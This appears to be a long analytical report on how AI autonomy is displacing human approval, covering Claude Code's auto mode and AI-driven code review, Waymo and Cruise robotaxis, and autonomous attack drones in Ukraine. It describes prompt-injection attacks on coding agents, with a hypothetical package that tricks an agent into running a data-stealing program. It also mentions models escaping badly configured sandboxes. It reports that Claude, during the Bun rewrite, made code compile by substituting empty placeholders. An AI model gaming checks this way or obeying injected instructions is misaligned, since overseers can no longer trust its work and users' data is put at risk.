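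But few people review carefully, and auto mode did much better than the 1,053 testers in the 2026 experiment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands they were shown, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work.

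On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Approving actions had been the default for new users, who now had to change the setting if they wanted to do so. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests make people careless and that auto mode is a better solution. He notes that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands, but he worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, made 720 such attacks on three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download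 some files with a particular program before running the tests. The program secretly steals data, but the command would look routine, and he is not sure how any version of auto mode could stop it.

Willison prefers to run agents where they cannot reach anything valuable. When auto mode first appeared, he objected that AI-based protections are "non-deterministic by nature", as the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported. An AI model may block an action today and allow it tomorrow, whereas a firewall rule blocks the same connection every time. Resilient Cyber argues that many users would otherwise have no protection, and recommends combining fixed limits with AI checks. Fixed limits help only if someone sets them up properly. The newsletter also cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which advanced models escaped from badly configured sandboxes, the sealed environments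 meant to contain them.

Auto mode increases the agent's autonomy, but if Anthropic's figures are right, it also lets fewer dangerous commands through. People lose a form of control that most of them used badly, and they depend more on the second model. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, as saying that most companies' governance documents still name a human as the approver.

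### Review at a company that doubled its output

A programmer who no longer approves each action can still check the finished work. Software teams usually do this through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can examine before anyone merges them into the main code. One careful review at the end could replace hundreds of hurried approvals, if reviewers can keep up.

At one mid-sized software company, reviewers could not keep up with the code AI wrote. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company paid for commercial coding tools and set no spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling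 about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other developments at the company. Their main estimate was that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just submitting fragments to meet the target.

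The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company made up most of the difference with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
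| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing so quickly. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On the table's figures, the number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

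Delays gave the company a practical reason to rely less on human review. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received human comments took at least 73 hours to get through in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead, which relieved the queues and moved much of the reviewing from people to software. Management's target created the pressure, but the study does not establish whether management set it out of fear of competitors. The study therefore offers only limited support for the argument that competition forces companies to reduce oversight.

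The code did not become obviously worse. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down slightly from 91%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell a little. Developers were not disproportionately likely to follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against a slow one. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and a team cannot reverse a mistake until someone finds it. Code that no person has read may also be harder to repair later, which would be an early step towards the gradual loss of control described at the start.

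This company was unusually keen on AI, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers, and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. The typical gap in human review between AI and other pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it depends heavily on a few prolific people. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although developers merged the agents' work faster.

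In a 2026 survey, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. In an analysis of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. In Anthropic's February study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

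### The Bun rewrite

A project at Anthropic shows how much work a single engineer can delegate to coding agents. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The model usage would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released.

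He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to convert common patterns from one language to the other, then tried the method on three files. For the full translation, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for errors, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies received the changes without the first copy's reasoning and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.

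Sumner supervised the process more than the code. When copies of Claude began interfering with each other's files, he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Claude also made code compile by replacing the parts that failed with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewing copies to reject suspicious workarounds. He compared a good deal of the new code with the old and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences. But he could not have read everything, because the final change added more than a million lines, which would have taken 35 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

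Sumner relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in. He merged the Rust version only after it had passed all of them on every platform. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions, so a feature worked during debugging but failed for users. By Sumner's count, the rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and he says hardly anyone noticed.

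Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that tests can justify shipping a million lines of code that people have not reviewed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the old version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch everything. Sumner's main answer is that Rust's compiler automatically rejects many of the memory errors that Bun used to have. The compiler's checks cover an important class of bugs, except in the roughly 4% of the new code where Rust relaxes them. They do not catch translation errors, which accounted for many of the 19 faults.

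Bun is one of several such projects. Anthropic says its developers moved ten code packages to new languages in a single month. But translation suits this way of working unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. A team building something new has no original to compare it with and must write its own tests, or ask an agent to write them.

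## Robotaxis: full autonomy within set limits

Driverless taxis operate with less human approval than coding agents do. Nobody sits at the wheel or approves each turn or lane change. But the cars drive only in certain places and conditions, and in some states companies need permits that officials can suspend.

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, leads the American market. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 American metropolitan areas and was preparing to enter another dozen cities (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (cited in Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026).

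### Who does the driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that American car insurers fund, explains the upper levels. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the driver must stay alert and be ready to take over at all times. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching in some conditions but must take over when the car asks. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision within specified conditions, and Waymo's cars belong here. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere and in any weather, but nobody has built one. (These levels are separate from the five that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose for AI agents.)

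Cars that need a human supervisor have their own dangers. IIHS warns that supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous, so drivers' attention fades, and that many drivers trust the car too much. Professional supervisors can fail in the same way. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee supervising it looked at her phone. As with approval requests in programming, these failures support removing the supervisor only if the car can drive safely without one.

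Level 4 applies only inside a car's operational design domain, the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself. Until the end of 2024, Waymo's domain excluded freeways for cars without a human driver. The domain doesn't limit how many decisions the car makes inside it, so a company can extend autonomy a long way without changing the SAE level. In October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

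Waymo says its cars can also request information from a remote worker in difficult or unusual situations. A car facing a blocked street might send a question about whether the road is closed. The worker can answer or suggest a way round, but by Waymo's account the car's software continues to steer and brake, and determines whether to follow the suggestion. Remote workers can therefore help with problems that can wait a few seconds. If a child runs into the road, no remote worker could react in time, so the car has to respond without human help.

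### How often Waymo's cars crash

The best recent evidence from outside Waymo is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study submitted to a journal. It compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles that humans drove in the same years and urban areas, excluding freeways for both.

The main difficulty was deciding what to count. During those years, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact between a robotaxi and another object, whereas human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported to the police. The researchers removed duplicate reports, then incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash. They read the remaining 736 reports, from several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported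 each incident to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Causing non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Involving one vehicle | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
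| Hit from behind by the only other vehicle | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The overall result is clear, but the cyclist figure is so uncertain that Waymo could be much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists. Results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, which could have distorted the total, but the overall reduction is still about 67% when each city's human rate is weighted by Waymo's mileage there.

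Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes on ordinary streets than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, or about three crashes instead of the 58 the company would have expected.

These calculations use methods from peer-reviewed papers, but Waymo's researchers were heavily involved in writing those papers. The calculations increase the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that increase, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The calculations also adjust for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which the IIHS study does not.

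Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, the study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than for people driving newer cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

### Objections to the safety figures

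No Waymo employee co-wrote the IIHS study, but the mileage came from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Inflated mileage would make the cars look safer, but Waymo would have had to report more than three times its true mileage to account for the whole difference.

The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count matters more. Of their 736 reports, 372 involved Waymo cars with no driver. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate. Leaving out minor collisions is fair, because police records mostly leave them out for human drivers too, but the size of the reduction depends on which crashes the researchers judged to be minor. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked as reportable and 16% of the others.

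Teoh and colleagues also caution that outperforming human drivers does not make a car "safe". Their human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so the study cannot show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers. They could not adjust for speed limits or time of day either, because nobody publishes mileage broken down that way.

Empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries, since nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of its 64 crashes. But Waymo says its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they inflated were 95% rarer than for human drivers. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

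Waymo has still driven too few miles to support a conclusion about deaths, as the company itself says. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about one fatal crash, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none, so having none is only weak evidence that its cars are safer. Its 271 million miles to June 2026 would have produced about six at the same rate, and the difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo had no more than one.

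### The Cruise crash

In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise lost its permission within three months.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further.

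The next day, Cruise employees met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. The department later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that employees had intended officials to learn about the dragging from the video. The employees did not point it out, and a poor internet connection may have prevented officials at some meetings from seeing it.

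On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company laid off about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise had also omitted the dragging from its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty, then admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. That December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

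The two federal penalties totaled $2 million. A company investing billions could treat that as a minor expense, and a charge that small would not make either firm in the earlier example keep human review. Losing its permits immediately stopped Cruise's driverless business in California, while Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. In this market, a company could not gain from carelessness or from hiding a failure if it lost the right to operate as a result.

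The case does not prove that Cruise, which California suspended, was more dangerous than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged that the company's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of Cruise's driverless crashes (22%) and ten of Waymo's (16%). Those counts are small, and Cruise did not publish enough mileage to compare the two companies' crash rates. The department responded to one terrible crash and to what it believed was deception. It also needed information from Cruise to judge the crash, which is a weakness in any licensing system. The suspension may not have been decisive, since General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis 14 months after the crash, and partly for commercial reasons.

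### Regulation as the fleet grows

In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The NTSB can make recommendations but cannot take cars off the road. NHTSA can require a recall, though companies often issue recalls themselves. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites two examples from May 2025, when Waymo recalled 1,200 vehicles after minor collisions and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled its software after a crash in Las Vegas.

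Since June 2025, federal rules have not required companies to report the most trivial collisions. This should make the data easier to use, but no national rule requires companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report it by month and location, and to state whether a human driver was supervising. They also want crash reports to distinguish remote workers who advise a car from those who drive it. They had to read hundreds of reports to get their results, and they consider that method unsustainable as fleets grow. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, regulators could be slow to notice a software update that made crashes somewhat more common without causing an especially shocking one.

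### What a general-purpose agent lacks

A robotaxi has a bounded task. It carries people on public roads under traffic laws that change slowly, and its maker can map and test the area in advance. A general-purpose software agent might repair a database and then answer customers' emails, using tools it didn't have when its developer tested it. A business can set narrower limits, for example by allowing an agent only to approve refunds of up to $50, which would work much like an operational design domain. But people buy general-purpose agents partly to avoid defining every job beforehand.

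Driving failures are also easier to count. A crash usually leaves damage or an injury, and the miles driven show how many chances there were to crash. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats comparisons that include mileage as stronger evidence than incident reports, provided that the human and automated driving took place in similar conditions. Incident reports without mileage can still reveal patterns. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that automated and human-driven cars have, so it can include companies that keep their mileage secret, but it cannot show which kind of car crashes less often.

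Software agents have no obvious unit of use comparable to a mile driven. Counting actions would give equal weight to reading a file and deleting one. There are also no records of ordinary office mistakes, comparable to police crash reports, to provide a human benchmark.

The third difference is that no American regulator licenses general-purpose agents the way California licenses robotaxis. A robotaxi company has identifiable cars on public roads, so officials can tell whether it has obeyed a suspension. But a person can download an AI model and run an agent on a private computer, where no official would see it. Licensing could work better for agents that do specialised jobs in strictly regulated fields, such as medicine or banking, because a regulator could act against the hospital or bank that uses them.

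Cruise could also ground its whole fleet, so people still controlled whether the cars went out the next day, even though nobody could intervene in time to prevent the dragging. A company can likewise stop agents that run on its own servers, as long as it knows where they are and they cannot get around the order. Even then, stopping an agent halfway through a task may do damage. Cruise's engineers had chosen pulling over as the safe response to a minor collision, but on 2 October the car dragged the woman along the street as it pulled over.

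## Attack drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links that drones depend on, so pilots often lose control of their drones at a moment the enemy chooses, whereas Waymo can keep a person in the car until it thinks the software is ready. Russian and Ukrainian engineers have responded to the jamming by moving decisions from the pilot to software on the drone, starting with the last seconds of an attack.

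Ukraine, at least, began moving toward autonomous drones without much of a plan. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the American think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, found that Ukraine had no written strategy for autonomous warfare and no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Companies and military units were adopting whatever helped drones reach their targets.

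### How terminal guidance works

The most common Ukrainian-made attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter that carries explosives and blows up on impact. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and sends steering commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot can no longer see or steer. Jammers often protect the target, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends, so the link tends to fail during the final approach, when the pilot most needs it.

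Terminal guidance takes over for this last part of the flight. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now works as an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the usual version to Business Insider in August 2026. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, the pilot finds a target on the video and marks it, then software tracks the target and corrects the drone's course. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the target by itself. This also helps when nobody is jamming. For example, the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the connection in a steep dive.

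According to CSIS, autonomous navigation, including this final approach, raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. An attack then takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures warrant caution because many of the people CSIS interviewed make or use such systems. CSIS also says the strikes are not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expect them to land within a "reasonable radius".

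Even a much smaller improvement would justify the cost. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells the cheapest version of its guidance module for $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). If an army adds one to a $500 drone and the hit rate rises from 20% to 70%, the cost per hit falls from $2,500 to about $930. The module would lower the cost per hit as long as it raised the hit rate above 26%.

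Early results at the front were mixed. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, another American think tank, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such systems for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble following moving targets and their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS reported an average recognition range of 1 km in combat around the same time. Better cameras might explain the difference, or CSIS may have spoken to more optimistic developers.

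Terminal guidance is also useless if the link fails before the pilot has found a target. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. A drone that loses its link this early has to navigate by itself and perhaps find its own target. Jamming therefore gives engineers a reason to automate earlier parts of the flight.

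### Fibre-optic drones

Armies can also protect the link between pilot and drone. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so radio jamming has no effect on the link.

The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia and Ukraine both turned to fibre-optic drones after having problems with machine vision. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, and fibre-optic drones are simple enough to mass-produce. Russia used them from mid-2024 for precise strikes on armoured equipment. In May 2025 a Ukrainian company commander said that Ukrainian forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones, while Ukraine raced to catch up with Russian production.

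Jamming therefore does not make autonomy inevitable. Both armies chose a better link instead of waiting for better software, because the link was available and it worked. Russia did something similar after losing access to Starlink in early 2026. According to The Strategist, it put more effort into mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay signals to one another, which makes them harder to jam.

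But a cable limits a drone's range and movement, and each drone still needs a pilot. Ukraine's mid-range drones attack supply lines more than 100 km behind the front, too far for a cable to be practical. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study by the Ukrainian technology site AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute, argues that an army without Starlink or a large relay network can strike distant targets only at coordinates it already knows. Drones that search by themselves could hunt moving targets in a chosen area. According to the study, this is why Russia is pursuing full autonomy. Fibre-optic control thus reduces the need for autonomy mainly near the front.

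### What the software can do

Terminal guidance is only one of several tasks that software can take over. The others have progressed at very different rates:

| Task | What the software does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Follows a target that a person has marked | Wide use |
| Navigation without satellite signals | Compares camera images with stored maps | Wide use, especially over long distances |
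| Target recognition | Identifies objects such as tanks or fuel stores | Wide use in video analysis; growing but unreliable on drones |
| Target selection | Chooses which object to attack | Trials and some combat use |
| Coordination | Lets drones share out tasks and adapt to one another | Small trials; larger swarms only claimed |

These features can be in wide use without being on most drones. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, according to CSIS, but it built nearly 2 million drones that year, or about 200 for every AI-enhanced one. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist in 2026 that more than 70 AI and computer vision systems were in use at the front, but he did not say how many drones used them.

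**Navigation** is the oldest of these technologies. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s. According to AIN, the equipment that does this in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg, while a newer Russian module is built around a computer the size of a credit card. Russia uses the newer module in its Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones. Such a computer costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Snow can still confuse the software by changing how the ground looks.

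**Recognition** is less dependable. Tsvok says Ukraine's system for analysing battlefield video detects about 70% of enemy equipment and takes about 2.2 seconds per target. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI on drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). Merlin Hipp, whose company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure is the model's confidence in its answers, which may differ from how often it is right.

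Opponents also try to fool recognition software. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases. Ukraine said some of them used AI to continue after losing contact with their operators. Russia afterwards repainted its aircraft and put tyres on them, which an Institute for the Study of War researcher thought could confuse software trained on ordinary pictures.

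There is little firm evidence that attack drones **coordinate** with one another. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert saw six Russian drones flying together, with differently coloured wings so that they could recognise one another. In March 2026, a drone with coloured circles on its body crashed in central Kyiv, and some experts suggested that Russia had AI swarms. Geekweek's *Roje AI czy dezinformacja?* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on military technology, thought the find could be disinformation and that Russia had probably dropped the wreckage from another drone. Ukraine's Pasika system lets one operator manage dozens of drones, but the drones need not coordinate with one another.

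### Have drones begun to choose their own targets?

In a study from June 2025 or earlier, CSIS concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Drones could perform parts of an attack but typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. On 2 June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War made the narrower claim that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

The Institute had already heard of an exception: the six Russian drones with coloured wings, which reportedly detected and selected targets themselves, without an operator having to authorise the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in tests. By comparison, Ukraine alone had built more than 5,000 drones a day in 2024. If the reports were right, drones were already selecting their own targets in combat, but rarely.

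In January 2026, the makers of some systems used in the war acknowledged that these systems could attack soldiers without human input, according to *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), Newser's summary of a New York Times report. But Euromaidan Press, which interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts that year, concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, though one interviewee, a drone developer who uses the name Walrus, said that both sides had the capability and were not yet using it widely.

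In the best-documented case, on 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, towards a petrol station in the southern city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times account summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, software on the drone, apparently trained to recognise propane tanks, then picked the exact target. The drone failed to clear a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

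Investigators saw several signs that nobody was steering the drones. The drones in the group gave off no radio signals, and investigators found no antennas for remote control. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that computers recovered from this attack and from test drones were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images and the list of objects the drones were supposed to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin modules, which start at $249, and said that it does not sell them in Russia. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

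Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, but the physical evidence is much stronger than a manufacturer's claim or a video of a drone hitting a tank. It also suggests the drone's autonomy was narrower than "fully autonomous" might imply, because people chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there. The three people died because the drone hit a building on its way, so the immediate failure was in navigation rather than recognition.

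Ukraine says it has made similar attacks. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. If that report is correct, CSIS's conclusion was already too categorical when it was published.

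By December 2026 Ukrainian officials described more frequent use against Kyiv. On 2 December Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones, almost all at the capital. Infokava's *Russian daytime jet-drone attack on Kyiv kills 10, damages German embassy* reports ten deaths according to the city's emergency service and nine according to the mayor. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the president, said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov* that Ukraine had jammed both satellite navigation and radio control over the city, so the drones were using autonomous guidance and striking essentially "at random".

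The Financial Times also reported that Russia is increasingly using drones with AI target detection against Kyiv, according to the Ukrainian summary *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026). Beskrestnov said that a jammed drone normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that a different program makes it strike anywhere. Neither he nor the Air Force said how many of the 35 drones had selected their own targets. Some of the damage came from drones that Ukraine had shot down, so the death toll is not a measure of the harm from autonomous targeting.

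Later events have fit the Institute for the Study of War's assessment better than CSIS's. Drones that choose their own targets are now used in combat, and there seem to be more of them than in 2025, but nobody has published a reliable count or shown that they account for a large share of attacks.

### Manpower and the enemy's progress

Like jamming, having fewer soldiers than Russia pushes Ukraine toward greater autonomy. CSIS describes replacing soldiers with machines as an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's armed forces. Remote control alone can get soldiers out of danger, but it still requires operators. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with no infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people operated from a distance.

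Autonomy could reduce the number of operators needed too. Walrus expects one person will be able to direct strikes on several targets at once. Russia's Rubicon drone unit prioritizes attacking drone operators, who could work from farther away if their drones were more autonomous. New operators also need less skill. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas training previously required extensive flight time.

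Each side is also afraid of falling behind. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, predicted that Ukraine would have to win the race for full autonomy by 2027. Tsvok says that whoever makes decisions faster has the advantage in modern war. In the winner-takes-all model described earlier, teams take more risks the more they mind a rival winning, and armies at war mind this more than most rivals do.

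The risk of hitting their own troops gives armies a reason to limit drones' autonomy. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 warned that a drone flying 200 km alone could develop a fault and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. The risk works like the liability charge in the two-firm example, because the army that launches a drone suffers some of the harm if the drone makes a mistake. This reason for limiting autonomy is much weaker when an army fires at an enemy city where it has no troops.

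AIN argues that an army with enough cheap drones can accept a 25% error rate because the drones that hit their targets will do enough damage. But a drone that misses its target may still hit something else. At that rate, if 1,000 drones got through, 250 could strike the wrong thing, which in a city could easily be someone's home.

### Whether a person is still in control

Supporters of today's systems emphasise that people still choose the targets. Zhluktenko says that all systems deployed at the time of his interview still involved people significantly, particularly in choosing the target. CSIS reports that in Ukraine people decide whether to attack, and operators can override autonomous functions.

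This is mostly right for terminal guidance, because the pilot has seen the target and decided to attack before the software takes over. But an override works only while the drone can receive commands, and terminal guidance is meant for when it can't. If an ambulance drives between the drone and its target after the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack. Nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing either, but a drone, unlike a shell, may start following a different vehicle that looks like its target.

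El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a Spanish version of the New York Times report, says that some experts argue autonomous weapons are safer. La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma*, drawing on the same report, says that self-guided drones can search for objects such as military trucks more precisely than a human pilot. The Ukrainian officer's experience with missed tanks suggests otherwise, and many of the weapons in Newser's summary were less precise than a skilled pilot. Software could reduce some errors, such as a tired pilot's poor steering, but still be worse than a human at telling a soldier from a farmer.

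The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement. Other critics doubt that human involvement is enough. AIN cites a June 2025 study by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on systems that recommend targets for a person to approve. Blanchard and Bruun warn that operators may trust the software more than their own judgement. As AI produces recommendations faster, operators have less time to check each one, until approval becomes a formality. A separate study by the UN's disarmament research institute found that effective control also depends on operators' training, their displays and the time they have to decide.

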